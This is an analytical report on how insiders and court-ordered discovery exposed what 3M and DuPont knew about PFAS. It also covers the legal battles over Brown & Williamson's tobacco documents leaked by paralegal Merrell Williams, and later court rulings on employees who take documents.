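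3M had known for about twenty years that PFOS was in human blood. In the 1970s two academic scientists, Donald Taves and Warren Guy, found a fluorochemical in human blood and asked the company whether Scotchgard could be the source. Richard Newmark, a 3M scientist, told Hansen in 1998 that his own experiments had identified it as PFOS, and that company lawyers had urged his laboratory not to admit it. Newmark told Lerner that he no longer remembered any of this, but ProPublica has published an extract from Hansen's notes of the conversation. 3M had also fed PFOS to animals in the late 1970s, but nobody told Hansen about those studies. A daily dose of 4.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, vastly more than ordinary people take in, could kill a monkey within weeks.

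In early 1999 she presented her findings to 3M's chief executive, Livio DeSimone, and other executives. She remembers that they asked who had ordered the research and whom she had told, and that DeSimone appeared to fall asleep. Her boss, Dale Bacon, then told her that another scientist would lead the work and that she should not ask what her results meant. DeSimone has since died, Bacon said he did not remember specifics, and 3M did not answer questions about the meeting.

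Hansen did not know that her results had already reached the EPA. Federal law requires companies to report evidence that a chemical poses a substantial risk, and in May 1998 3M told the agency that it had measured PFOS in blood samples from around the country. A year later it reported 14 other fluorochemicals that her team had found. 3M left the animal studies from the 1970s out of the first letter and played down the danger in both letters.

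ProPublica does not mention any confidentiality agreement that kept Hansen quiet afterwards, or any attempt by her to use a whistleblower law. She moved to another part of 3M and stayed until it eliminated her job in October 2022. She told Lerner that her expertise was in detecting chemicals, not in what they did to people, and that 3M's medical director had said there were no effects. Her pay also helped support a family of five. She agreed when Lerner suggested that she might not have wanted to know. She looked up the health research only in 2021, after a comedy programme covered PFAS, and wrote to Lerner three months after leaving the company. A law against retaliation could have done little for her before 2021, because she did not believe she had a hazard to report.

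Johnson told Lerner that he had himself found PFOS in blood from the general public in the late 1970s. He said that when he hired the outside laboratory twenty years later, he knew it would test blood-bank samples and find PFOS in them. "It was time," he said. He then took early retirement and left Hansen to deal with the managers. If this is true, he used a routine assignment to reveal a fact that he was unwilling to report in his own name. A 1991 report he wrote on measuring PFOS shows that he had worked on the problem before, but only his own account supports the motive.

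### Richard Purdy's resignation letter

Richard Purdy studied the effects of 3M's chemicals on wildlife. On 28 March 1999 he resigned in an email to his managers and two EPA officials, Charles Auer and Richard Hefter. The email, *Rich Purdy's resignation* (1999), calls PFOS "the most insidious pollutant since PCB", referring to a notorious group of industrial chemicals.

Purdy's most important example was that 3M's scientists had found PFOS in eaglets shortly before the company's report to the EPA in May 1998. The eaglets were so young that they had eaten only fish their parents caught in remote lakes, so the chemical was moving through the food chain far from any factory. Purdy complained that 3M had told the agency only that PFOS was in the blood of animals, "which is true but omits the most significant information". He also said he had spent nine months asking for a sample of a chemical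 to test, which the division had apparently had all along. By the time 3M started telling customers how far PFOS had spread, in January 1999, Purdy had already told some of them himself.

Purdy wrote that his assessment showed a "greater than 100% probability of harm to sea mammals", which is impossible as worded. In Minnesota Public Radio's *Toxic Traces* (2005), he explained that he had estimated the exposure of seals and killer whales and found it higher than the concentrations known to affect animals. He was probably expressing the ratio between the two as a percentage. The estimate rested on preliminary measurements of fish meal, and 3M's reporting committee wanted a validated figure before it reconsidered the matter. Larry Zobel, the company's medical director, defended that general policy to Minnesota Public Radio, saying that 3M sent in results once it was sure of them. Purdy's account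 of the delay weakens this defence. He wrote that the committee had called the analysis a high priority, but that three months later nobody had done it.

According to Purdy, managers also told staff not to write down their thoughts about the chemicals, in case a court later ordered the company to hand over their notes. For a time, managers had staff stamp whatever they did write "attorney-client privilege". Zobel remembered having such a stamp, but said the practice was brief and had little effect.

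There is no sign that 3M punished Purdy for the letter. Its safety director testified that he had wanted to "try to satisfy" Purdy's concerns, according to FOX 9's *3M watchdog says he 'agonized' over PFAS chemicals in video deposition*. Purdy went back to work and left for good in February 2000, after 19 years at the company. He later spoke to several news organisations, and none of their reports mentions a secrecy agreement or a claim under a whistleblower law.

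### The farmer's lawsuit and Bernard Reilly's emails

DuPont's secrets came out mainly because cattle died on a farm near Parkersburg, West Virginia. The farmer, Wilbur Tennant, blamed a DuPont landfill next to his land, and in 1998 he asked a lawyer named Robert Bilott for help. Bilott usually defended chemical companies, but he took the case and sued in the summer of 1999, as Rich (2016) recounts in *The Lawyer Who Became DuPont's Worst Nightmare*. Gaber and colleagues date the suit to 1998, but its case number, 6:99-0488, supports the later year.

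DuPont and the EPA each chose three vets to investigate. The vets blamed poor nutrition, inadequate veterinary care and flies. DuPont had already found a great deal of C8 in the creek where the cattle drank, according to Rich, but the vets' report did not mention it.

On 21 April 2000, Bernard Reilly, one of DuPont's in-house lawyers, emailed a consultant to ask for help defending the case. He wrote that the landfill had a measurable effect on the stream as it reached the farm, and that C8 travels in surface water and groundwater. He added that DuPont calculated the risk to the cows as negligible.

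Bilott had been requesting documents about the landfill for months, but he did not know which chemical to ask about. That August he found a single paper mentioning PFOA in the creek, according to HuffPost's *Welcome to Beautiful Parkersburg, West Virginia*. When he asked for more, Reilly sent colleagues an obscene email warning that the farmer's lawyer had finally noticed PFOA. DuPont refused to hand over its papers on the chemical until Bilott obtained a court order in the autumn, and then sent him more than 110,000 pages.

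On 6 March 2001 Bilott sent a 972-page submission, including 136 exhibits, to the head of the EPA, the US attorney general and West Virginia's regulators. In it, Bilott (2001) wrote that DuPont had found C8 in a public water supply near its plant at 1.5 parts per billion in 1984 and 2.2 in 1988, above its own guideline of 1. The company had also dug up contaminated sludge at the plant and moved about 7,100 tons of it to the unlined landfill beside the Tennants. By April 1990 it knew that water entering the creek from the landfill contained up to 1.6 parts per million of C8, or 1,600 times the drinking-water guideline. Bilott asked the agencies to regulate C8 and the EPA to stop DuPont from using it in manufacturing until the company could show that it was safe.

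In June 2000, DuPont gave the EPA information about its use of C8 but did not mention a study in which two monkeys had become so ill that researchers had to kill them. It received a draft of Bilott's letter in November, and in January it sent the agency revised information about its releases. Mother Jones' *Coming Clean* (2001) reports that DuPont asked a federal judge to stop Bilott from speaking at an EPA hearing on 27 March 2001. Its lawyer said the publicity could prejudice a jury, and pointed to the box-office success of *Erin Brockovich*, a film about a pollution lawsuit. The judge refused, and Bilott spoke but got little of the press attention DuPont had feared.

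Reilly's emails make DuPont look bad, but they also show him arguing with the company. In a 2000 message that Gaber and colleagues quote, he wrote that the plant knew it had to go public first, "better late than never". That November his colleague John Bowman wrote that the two of them had been "unsuccessful in even engaging" company officials in a meaningful discussion. Bowman recommended "getting out in front and acting responsibly" to reduce the risk of punitive damages. In October 2001 Reilly was still complaining, this time to his son, that the business wanted to avoid attention even though everything would come out in the litigation. By then he was briefing the EPA for DuPont on contaminated drinking water and asking the agency to be patient.

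This does not make Reilly a whistleblower. He owed DuPont a lawyer's duty of confidentiality, and he wanted openness partly to protect the company in court. DuPont also fought to keep Bowman's memo secret, arguing that the memo was privileged and that the company had handed it over by mistake. Associated Press' *DUPONT PLANT Court unseals memos concerning suit over chemical contamination* reports that West Virginia's Supreme Court voted 5–0 in 2004 to unseal it. A DuPont lawyer responded that the unsealed papers contained individuals' opinions, not the company's.

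### Glenn Evers and the food wrappers

Glenn Evers, a chemical engineer, worked at DuPont for 22 years and helped develop grease-resistant coatings for food packaging. In November 2005 he went public through the Environmental Working Group (EWG), a campaign organisation that had obtained some of DuPont's internal papers. EWG's *Study Results Show Company Found Safer Ways to Coat Food Packaging* (2005) sets out his account.

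In 1987, DuPont scientist Richard Goldbaum found that a coating called Zonyl RP could contaminate food at more than three times the federal limit. Two alternatives were at half the limit. Evers received the results and told Goldbaum, and then Goldbaum's superior, that continuing to sell the coating would be unethical. Both said they were "taking care of it". DuPont kept making Zonyl RP, which can break down in the body into PFOA.

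The 1987 memo supports Evers's account of the test, but his account of the conversations relies on his memory. ABC News' *Whistleblower Questions Safety of Food Packaging* (2005) describes the memo a little differently, as showing three times as much contamination as DuPont had first expected. DuPont denied any cover-up and said it had always complied with FDA rules. The FDA was investigating but still considered the packaging safe.

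Evers had lost his job in 2002, according to Down To Earth's *Papered over*. By 2005 he was suing DuPont, which he said had fired him for opposing its practices. DuPont said he "lost his job in a restructuring". ABC News does not say which law he relied on. The lawsuit gave him a reason to attack the company, but the memo long predated the dispute. Evers (2019) later described himself to Congress as an "internal whistle blower", which is accurate for his years at DuPont. He took his concerns outside the company only after losing his job.

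The four cases compare as follows. The last column counts from the date when the employee or the company knew.

| Person | What they knew | Who they told inside, and the response | What held them back | Whistleblower law used | How long the public waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen | PFOS in the public's blood (1997) | Managers and the chief executive; 3M took her off the research | Trust in 3M, need for income | None reported | 3 years for the finding, 27 for her story |
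| Purdy | PFOS in wildlife (1998) | Managers; 3M delayed tests but let him return | Orders not to write concerns down | None reported | About 3 years, until he spoke to the press |
| Reilly | C8 in water near DuPont's plant (known to DuPont by 1984) | Company officials, who avoided the subject | A lawyer's duty of confidentiality | None reported | 16 years, until a water utility told customers |
| Evers | Coating contaminating food (1987) | Goldbaum and his superior; DuPont kept selling it | Probably his job | Sued over dismissal; law not reported | 18 years |

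### How far ahead the companies were

Gaber and colleagues found a head start of at least 21 years in Bilott's documents, but their summary puts it at forty. The longer figure apparently runs from a DuPont document of 1970 to 2011, when a science panel began to link PFOA to cancers and other diseases in people. Gaber's team searched a medical database for toxicity studies up to 2002 to establish what the public could have known, and found 595 results, only 66 of them from before 1980.

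Outsiders had some information in the meantime. According to the same paper, 3M's medical director published a study in 1980 that reported fluorochemicals in workers' blood. Animal studies in the 1980s found liver damage, and some researchers warned that PFOA might pose a severe health risk. The delay is clearer for individual findings.

| Finding | When a company had it | When it came out |
|---|---|---|
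| PFOS kills laboratory monkeys | 3M, late 1970s | Mother Jones reported it in 2001 |
| PFOS is in the general public's blood | 3M, late 1970s | 3M told the EPA in 1998 and the press in 2000 |
| Two exposed workers had babies with birth defects | DuPont, 1981 | Bilott told regulators in 2001 |
| C8 is in public drinking water | DuPont, 1984 | A water utility told customers in 2000 |
| Zonyl RP contaminates food more than expected | DuPont, 1987 | Evers and EWG publicised it in 2005 |

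Some of the silence was deliberate. In spring 1978 a 3M committee discussed whether the company had to tell the government about new animal results and about PFAS in workers' blood. Confidential minutes show that the committee judged the evidence too weak to require a report, according to Spencer (2021) in the Star Tribune. The following year 3M executives consulted Harold Hodge, a respected toxicologist. He told them to find out whether the chemicals were in people, and warned of "a serious problem" if the levels were high, widespread and slow to fall. ProPublica found that the official notes left out this warning.

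Gaber and colleagues also looked for tobacco-industry tactics in these papers. They found mostly "the production of silence", in which unfavourable studies went unpublished, and less effort to manufacture doubt. Later evidence suggests that 3M also falsely reassured its customers. Salvidge and Hosea (2025) report newly uncovered documents showing that 3M described its firefighting foams as harmless and biodegradable when it knew that they contained persistent toxic chemicals. The 2026 review *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time* adds that DuPont discovered contaminated drinking water early but apparently made no intense effort to understand or control the spread. That review relies partly on an earlier analysis of industry papers, so it is not wholly independent confirmation.

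The companies' main defence was that their workers were healthy. Zobel said that some 3M employees had 60 to 1,000 times as much of the chemicals in their blood as the general public, but that the company could not attribute any illness to the chemicals. DuPont made a similar argument in its written reply to Bilott, though it accepted that C8 persists in the body. This was real evidence, but Minnesota Public Radio pointed out that 3M's studies tended to focus on male plant workers, not pregnant women or children.

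DuPont also told Rich that it had volunteered health information to the EPA over the years. When he asked for proof, it sent him two letters addressed to West Virginia agencies, from 1982 and 1992, citing studies that questioned whether PFOA harmed people. 3M paid $1.5 million in 2006, without admitting wrongdoing, after the EPA accused it of repeatedly failing to report hazards promptly. 3M now says that its handling of PFAS has changed along with the science and society's expectations.

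### Whether insiders exposed PFAS

On 16 May 2000, less than fourteen months after Purdy's letter, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS and related chemicals. It is unclear how much his letter contributed to that decision. In it, Purdy told Auer, who ran the EPA division that dealt with these chemicals, what 3M had left out about the eaglets and that managers were stalling. About two months after the letter, 3M reported the 14 other fluorochemicals in human blood. Purdy may have sped up that report, although Hansen's results gave the company enough reason to make it.

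But 3M had already told the EPA about PFOS in blood in 1998. In his chronology, Bilott gives more weight to November 1999, when 3M reported early results from the monkey study, in which even the lowest dose of C8 had damaged the animals' livers. Within a few months the EPA told 3M that it planned stricter regulation, and the announcement soon followed. Purdy's letter could have made officials less willing to trust the company, but the sequence of events can be explained without it. 3M attributed the decision to its "principles of responsible environmental management". Purdy told Minnesota Public Radio that 3M had at least stopped when it saw what it had done, while DuPont kept going.

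Bilott's documents could not have prompted 3M's decision either, since he only began asking about C8 three months after the announcement. The facts that put pressure on 3M came largely from its own scientists' assigned work, and the EPA learned of them because the company had to report them.

At DuPont, documents the company was forced to hand over made much more difference than insiders did. Reilly and Bowman had urged openness without success, and Evers did not come forward until the EPA was already pursuing the company. The EPA built that case on evidence from Tennant's lawsuit. A class action followed in 2001, and its settlement paid for the science panel.

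Even so, the documents' usefulness depended on what employees had put in them. Evers said DuPont made researchers label their paper files with a destruction date and sent staff to check that they complied. Purdy told Minnesota Public Radio that he had deliberately put one of his concerns in an email because a court might one day order 3M to produce it. More than 18 years after he resigned, lawyers in Minnesota's pollution lawsuit against 3M questioned him under oath about PFAS. The company settled the suit for $850 million.

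## How courts ruled on stolen tobacco documents

Brown & Williamson's papers became public because the paralegal Merrell Williams secretly copied them at a law firm, whereas DuPont's papers on C8 reached regulators because a court made the company hand them to Robert Bilott. From 1993 to 1995, Brown & Williamson went to courts in several states to get the copies back, or at least find out who had them. It mostly lost outside Kentucky, but none of those courts held that Williams had been free to take the papers.

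### A paralegal with a claim of his own

Merrell Williams, who had a doctorate in literature, joined the Louisville law firm Wyatt, Tarrant & Combs in early 1988 for $9 an hour. The firm was sorting thousands of Brown & Williamson's papers for use in lawsuits over smokers' deaths. Williams hid pages in a slit in his overcoat lining and under an old weight-loss corset, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merrell Williams Jr. dies at 72; former paralegal fought Big Tobacco* (2013). The company later claimed that he had signed two agreements never to disclose clients' documents, according to court filings cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Lawyers Try to Smoke Out Possible Mole*.

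The firm laid him off in 1992. He had smoked the company's Kool cigarettes for almost thirty years, and when he needed a quintuple heart bypass, he blamed the cigarettes and the stress of the job. In July 1993 his lawyer, J. Fox DeMoisey, wrote to the firm about an unnamed client who had copied papers because he was "shocked at the fraud and hoax" he saw in them. DeMoisey said he had advised the client to return the papers because attorney-client privilege might cover them. But he also said he would sue and demand the same papers in discovery if the client could not get a settlement for his health claim.

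The letter makes it hard to see Williams purely as a man trying to warn the public. Former colleagues went further in sworn statements, and one called him "a conniving opportunist". But the company was also willing to discuss a cash payment in return for keeping the documents secret, according to DeMoisey's account in *the cigarette papers*, an article for The Nation (Weiner, 1996). The company also wanted DeMoisey to promise never to represent a smoker again. He smoked Marlboros himself and would agree only if he could still sue their maker on his own behalf. The talks failed.

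The law firm sued Williams, and Brown & Williamson joined the suit. In September 1993 a Kentucky court ordered him to return whatever he still had and not to disclose anything he had learned in the job. He gave back two boxes of documents, his computer and an inch-thick description of what he had read. The order stopped him from discussing the papers even with his own lawyer. Judge Thomas Wine relaxed that restriction only in November 1995, when the papers were already on the internet. The company was still asking Wine to hold Williams in criminal contempt, which carried a six-month prison term.

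### How the copies spread

Other copies were already circulating. Richard Scruggs, the Mississippi lawyer who later represented Jeffrey Wigand, publicly acknowledged passing some to Congress. The New York Times published the first story about them on 7 May 1994.

Five days later a box of about 4,000 pages reached Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The return address was "Mr Butts", a cigarette character in the comic strip Doonesbury. In *Stubbing out the truth* (1996), Glantz recalls letting anyone who asked see the papers, as long as they did not name him. He wanted time to write about them before the company sued, as he explains in *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents available here* (2025). Brown & Williamson guessed that the professor in the news reports was Richard Daynard, who taught law in Boston. Daynard fought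 the company's subpoena for several months, partly to give Glantz more time.

Glantz gave the box to the university library because visitors were crowding his tiny office. The librarians could supervise only one reader at a time, so they decided to scan the papers for a CD-ROM and then for the web. These decisions later made the university's case much stronger, though they weren't part of a legal strategy.

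### Judge Greene and the "stolen goods" argument

At Brown & Williamson's request, Wine authorised subpoenas to news organisations and to two congressmen, Henry Waxman and Ron Wyden, whose subcommittee was investigating tobacco. The subpoenas required the congressmen to bring all the company's papers they held to the office of its lawyers, who would copy them. Only the company's lawyers could ask questions. The congressmen moved the dispute to a federal court in Washington, where Judge Harold Greene cancelled their subpoenas on 6 June 1994.

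In *Maddox v. Williams*, Greene (1994) relied mainly on the Speech or Debate Clause of the US Constitution, which says that members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other place" about their legislative work. Greene reasoned that Congress cannot legislate well without investigating, so the clause also protects its investigation files. The clause still applies if someone else obtained the papers illegally, as long as the members took no part. Brown & Williamson did not claim that Waxman or Wyden had taken part.

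Greene's second reason was that under the Supremacy Clause, which puts federal law above state law, a Kentucky court could not override a congressional investigation. He also criticized the company for calling the papers "stolen goods". They might be stolen property, he wrote, but they might also support a whistleblower's claim that the company had hidden a danger to the public. He argued that if judges considered only the theft, any company could suppress evidence of fraud or "nuclear or chemical contamination" by suing over how it got out. In his view, the right of federal health authorities to such evidence "clearly prevails over purely private claims involving contracts or torts".

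He did not decide whether Williams had stolen anything or whether the company could win damages from him. He also left open what would happen if a grand jury wanted the papers for a criminal case. The company asked him to reconsider because "intermediaries" had delivered the papers to Congress. He refused, since nobody had shown that a member of Congress had caused the copying or conspired in it.

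Greene had no power over the subpoenas to the press because the news organisations had not properly moved their dispute to his court. In July a Virginia judge cancelled one addressed to USA Today (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Judge quashes tobacco company subpoena*, 1994). He ruled that the company had not shown that it needed the material or had tried to get it elsewhere. A New York court later protected CBS for similar reasons.

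### How much survived the appeal

Brown & Williamson appealed and lost again in 1995, but the appeals court kept much less of Greene's reasoning than the result suggests. In Silberman (1995), in *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp., Appellant, v. Merrell Williams, et al., Appellees*, the court agreed that the Speech or Debate Clause barred the subpoenas. The clause protects Congress's ability to do its work, and demands for documents can disrupt that work as much as a lawsuit can. (The opinion dates Waxman's letter to the company and the first news stories to March 1994. This appears to be a slip for May, since a footnote lists the New York Times article of 7 May.)

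In another footnote, Silberman rejected the Supremacy Clause ground. The congressmen's own lawyers had conceded that the clause gave them no separate right. Greene had made his argument about stolen goods in that part of his opinion, so the argument lost its legal basis. The court also distanced itself from his remarks about what the papers probably contained and why the company wanted them. Neither Greene nor the appeal judges had read the papers. A whistleblower's lawyer can still quote Greene on stolen goods, but no court has to follow him.

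The appeals court assumed that Williams had stolen the documents and that lawyer-client privilege covered them. Greene had worried that exposing a source would deter others, but Silberman saw no reason to encourage people to steal papers and pass them to Congress. He doubted that Congress could keep stolen private property, such as a psychiatrist's records on an unpopular public figure, with impunity. He also suggested that members might face prosecution for knowingly receiving stolen goods.

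The company still lost because it had asked to copy the copies Congress held. Doing so would not have returned any property, since the company had never lost its originals, and would not have made the papers secret again. The company said it needed the copies to prove damages against Williams, but the papers had already gone to newspapers and universities, and it could check its own files. Its request was therefore no different from that of any other litigant who wanted to look through a congressional file. The court did not decide whether an owner could recover stolen papers from Congress, or whether Congress could use privileged papers as freely as any others.

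### The library case

In January 1995, Brown & Williamson learned where Glantz's copies were when a lawyer for a barber who had lung cancer but had never smoked told a Mississippi court that the papers could not be secret because they were in a public university library. In early February, the company's lawyers visited the library and demanded that the library return the documents, close them to readers and name everyone who had seen them. The library refused. Private investigators then watched the reading room through its glass walls, and the company sued the university.

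A judge temporarily barred the library from showing or publishing the papers, and they went to the campus police for safekeeping. In May the company asked the San Francisco Superior Court to grant a longer injunction, appoint a receiver to hold the documents or order their return. The court rejected all three requests on 25 May, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *School wins right to display controversial tobacco documents* (1995) and *Background on the Documents that Appear on this Web Site*, a note on the collection. The court kept the temporary ban for twenty days so the company could appeal. The Court of Appeal refused to extend the ban on 23 June, and the California Supreme Court also refused on 29 June, without giving a reason. The university released the papers the next day.

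The university's lawyer, Christopher Patti, made two main arguments. He said the dispute was about information rather than property, because nothing was missing from the company's files. He also said that because the library was about to publish, an order to stop it would restrain speech in advance, which American courts rarely allow. Weiner thinks the defence would have been considerably weaker if the box had stayed on Glantz's floor.

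The lower court let the library keep and publish its copies. The state supreme court then declined to keep the ban in force during an appeal, but it did not consider the merits. Some later summaries overstate that decision. The UCSF Industry Documents Library says that the court rejected the company's appeal, and Weiner writes that it approved the internet posting. Williams's own liability was a matter for the Kentucky courts.

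A company spokesman complained that the decision invited people to steal documents and "launder them" through the library so that plaintiffs' lawyers could call them public. The barber's lawyer had tried roughly that, but the judge was not persuaded at the time. By 1999 the courts were more relaxed about the papers. Before a Mississippi trial over a man named Butler, apparently the same barber, the judge told the tobacco companies not to call the documents "stolen" in front of the jury. He preferred "taken with or without authorization" (The Clarion-Ledger, 1999).

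Publishers still feared a lawsuit after the court victory, and more than two dozen turned down the book Glantz and his colleagues wrote about the papers. At the New Press, ten lawyers in a row warned that Brown & Williamson would sue whether or not it had grounds, and that the legal costs could close the publisher before it won the case. The University of California Press took the book, partly because its editor believed the university's lawyers, who had defended the library, would defend the press too.

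### What the papers showed

The Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA) published five articles on the documents in July 1995. By then Glantz's team had added papers from Congress, Brown & Williamson, and a former director of its parent company, BAT. *The Cigarette Papers*, the book by Glantz, Bero and colleagues, followed in 1996.

*Nicotine and addiction* (1995), one of the JAMA articles, covers research and comments by employees of the two companies from 1962 to 1984. The employees consistently treated nicotine as the drug that explained why people smoked, and in the earlier years they openly called it addictive. In the best-known example, a memo of 17 July 1963, Brown & Williamson's general counsel Addison Yeaman wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Yeaman also recommended acknowledging a possible link with cancer, so that the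 industry could work with health groups on removing the harmful parts of smoke. Like Bernard Reilly, a company lawyer at DuPont, he urged more openness and failed. A company scientist reported in 1965 that smoke had proved "weakly carcinogenic" in animal tests.

The papers also cover outside research that the industry funded. The industry told the public that scientists reviewed these projects, but *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) found that lawyers helped choose them and that scientific merit played little part. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) argues that lawyers would not have steered scientists away from certain subjects if the companies had really doubted that smoking was addictive and deadly. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a cautious lawyer might also avoid a study whose uncertain results could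 sway a jury. The writings of the companies' own scientists and lawyers are stronger evidence of what the companies believed.

The collection is also a skewed sample, because law firms were sorting the files by how much damage each paper could do in court, and Williams chose what to copy from files like these. It can prove what particular people knew, but it cannot show how typical the papers were. Brown & Williamson responded in May 1994 by releasing BAT studies that it said showed nicotine was not addictive.

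The Lancet's *AMA Rewrites Tobacco History* (1995) gave little weight to the publicity around the JAMA articles, noting that the press had reported most of the findings a year earlier. That is fair about the headlines, but the newspapers had seen only part of the material, and the articles and the website let other people check it. In August 1996 a Florida jury awarded $750,000 to a smoker with lung cancer. Glantz, who is hardly neutral about the documents, says they played a key role, and the jurors did see evidence that earlier juries had not.

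### The case against Williams

McDermott (2002) gives the fullest statement of the industry's position in *The Assault on the Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product Doctrine*. He represented the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds and discussed Williams under the heading "Crime Does Pay".

He starts from the premise that clients need to be able to tell their lawyers everything, including embarrassing facts, or they will get bad advice and be more likely to break the law. A related rule protects the notes and analysis that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. Law firms cannot handle large cases without paralegals, so these protections are worth little if any paralegal may decide that a client does not deserve them. A court can examine a disputed paper privately and decide whether the crime-fraud exception applies. Williams did not give a judge the chance to do this, and no court could make the copies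 secret again once they were on the internet.

McDermott also calls Williams's demand for a settlement an attempt at extortion, and says that Williams defied the Kentucky injunction by giving copies to lawyers suing the company. Scruggs and his colleagues, who stood to earn a great deal from suing tobacco companies, then gave him a paying job, co-signed a car loan, lent him money for a house without any paperwork and helped him buy a boat. Even if nobody had promised him any of this in advance, another paralegal with access to a client's secrets could conclude that leaking them would bring similar rewards.

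DeMoisey answered that the company had routed its most damaging papers through its lawyers to hide them, and that privilege never protects a fraud. A 1985 memo by Kendrick Wells, the company lawyer whom Wigand accused of having meeting minutes rewritten, gives this some support. PBS's *Act III, Scene 2* reproduces a passage in which Wells suggested pulling listed documents from the files, storing them in a basement and perhaps shipping them to BAT. A colleague was to tell his staff that this was part of an effort to remove "deadwood", and nobody was to make notes. McDermott's preferred private review works only if the other side knows that a paper exists and can ask for it.

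That is a good argument for disclosing the hidden research to a court or an investigator, but a weaker one for publishing everything in the boxes, some of which may have been ordinary legal advice. Nobody separated the research from any legal advice before the copies went out. Greene noted in 1994 that no prosecutor had charged Williams, and none ever did. The company eventually dropped its suits, so the Kentucky courts never decided whether the danger to the public excused him.

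### How courts have treated later cases

Since then, courts have had to decide more often whether an employee may take documents to support a complaint. They have mostly decided based on the details of each case.

In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), an insurance claims adjuster who was suing her employer over unequal pay gave her lawyers confidential customer files. The files were not evidence about pay, but she thought they would jog her memory about how the company had retaliated against her. The company fired her, and a federal appeals court held that the law on retaliation did not protect her sharing of the files, even though she had obtained them innocently in the course of her work and had given them only to her lawyers.

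In *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010), New Jersey's Supreme Court upheld a jury verdict for Joyce Quinlan, a human resources executive who had copied more than 1,800 pages for a sex discrimination suit. Her lawyer had used one of them, a performance appraisal of the man promoted over her, to question a witness. The court held that the company could have fired her for taking the appraisal, but not because her lawyer used it in the case. Five years later, in *State v. Saavedra*, the same court let prosecutors continue a criminal case against a school board employee who had taken hundreds of documents for her own lawsuit.

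*Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011) is closer to whistleblowing. Mary Cafasso learned that the company was eliminating her job and copied almost eleven gigabytes of its files. She then sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens bring fraud claims on the government's behalf. The company countersued her for breaking her confidentiality agreement and won. The appeals court saw some merit in an exception for people exposing fraud but did not adopt one. It said that anyone relying on such an exception would have to show why taking the documents was reasonably necessary, and that Cafasso could not do so because she had taken far too much.

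Across these decisions, the judges asked roughly the same questions:

- Did the employee come across the documents through normal work, or go looking for them?
- Who received them?
- How sensitive were they, and how closely did they bear on the complaint?
- Did the employee take only what was needed?
- Did a clear company policy or contract forbid it?
- Could the employee have preserved the evidence some other way, such as describing it to a lawyer who could request it in discovery?

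Williams would do badly on most of these. He saw the papers through his job, but he took thousands of pages that were at least partly privileged, broke an agreement and first tried to use them for his own claim. He would do best on the last question, because the company was trying to keep such papers out of discovery. The tests in *Niswander* and *Quinlan* also include how much a document helps the employee's own case, since both women were suing over discrimination. They offer no obvious way to weigh a document that matters mainly because a product is killing other people.

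Lawyers who accept copied papers take a risk too. After Hurricane Katrina, Cori and Kerri Rigsby, sisters who worked on claims for the insurer State Farm, suspected it of cheating its customers. They copied thousands of pages and gave them to Scruggs, the FBI, ABC and a federal prosecutor. Scruggs later faced a criminal contempt charge. A federal judge dismissed it in 2008 but saw "a cloud of impropriety" over Scruggs's conduct, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2008).

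## Court-ordered discovery compared with insider disclosure

Merrell Williams leaked about 4,000 pages. By 1998 the tobacco companies had handed about 35 million pages to the State of Minnesota under court orders, without anyone having to steal a document or break a confidentiality agreement. Insiders still mattered more than these page counts suggest, because smokers had been suing the industry since 1954 and for most of that time had got almost nothing through discovery.

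Three of the lawyers who brought the Minnesota case, Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999), wrote the fullest account of it, *Decades of Deceit*. They are partisan, but they base their description of the procedure largely on court orders.

### Why earlier lawsuits failed

In *Lartigue v. R.J. Reynolds*, which went to trial in 1960, the jury sided with the tobacco companies. The trial judge was sure the jurors had found it unproven that smoking caused Lartigue's cancer. An appeals court upheld the verdict, adding that a manufacturer does not insure its customers against the unknowable. R.J. Reynolds had held a survey since 1953 in which Claude Teague, one of its scientists, concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Ciresi and colleagues think company papers like this would have changed the verdict. Teague had reviewed existing research, so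 the plaintiff's experts could have read many of the same studies, but his survey would have made it much harder to call the risk unknowable.

Lawyers did better in the 1980s, when a court in the New Jersey case *Cipollone v. Liggett* made the industry release thousands of confidential pages. In a related case, *Haines*, Judge Lee Sarokin read some of the papers the companies were withholding, and in 1992 he found enough evidence of fraud to override lawyer-client privilege. An appeals court set his decision aside on procedural grounds and removed him from the case. The following year, the plaintiffs' law firm asked to withdraw, exhausted after a decade of tobacco litigation. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds had written in a 1988 memo that the company's strategy was to win by making its opponents spend all their money.

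The lawsuits of the 1980s produced about 1.7 million pages of documents, according to Walburn's *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (1999). But only 1,350 of the pages released before 1994 came from Brown & Williamson, and none from its parent, BAT. Williams therefore leaked roughly three times as many pages from these two companies as all earlier lawsuits combined had produced.

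### Requests and indexes

Minnesota and Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota, a health insurer, sued the tobacco companies in August 1994. They wanted to recover the $1.77 billion they said they had spent treating smokers, according to the Minnesota Daily's *State wants judge to allow release of tobacco documents*. The companies first offered only the papers they had already produced elsewhere. Many lawyers saw no need for more discovery because Williams's papers were so damaging, but Walburn and her colleagues thought the best documents were still hidden.

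When plaintiffs asked for the tobacco companies' documents, the companies' lawyers objected that they did not understand terms such as "smoking and health", "addictive" and "document destruction policies". The more important dispute was over the indexes that the lawyers had made of their clients' papers on smoking and health after *Cipollone*. R.J. Reynolds said it had spent $90 million on its index. The companies argued that the indexes were lawyers' work product, which the other side normally cannot see.

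After examining samples, Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick ordered the companies to hand over the facts about each document, such as its date, author, recipients and title, but not the lawyers' opinions. He calculated that without those facts, five lawyers working twelve hours a day would need nine years to read the nine million pages then expected. The companies appealed as far as the US Supreme Court and lost, but the dispute took sixteen months and eight trial court orders.

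The indexes gave Minnesota's lawyers much of the help an insider might have given. They showed which papers existed and who had written them, so the lawyers could ask for particular documents and notice when a company left something out.

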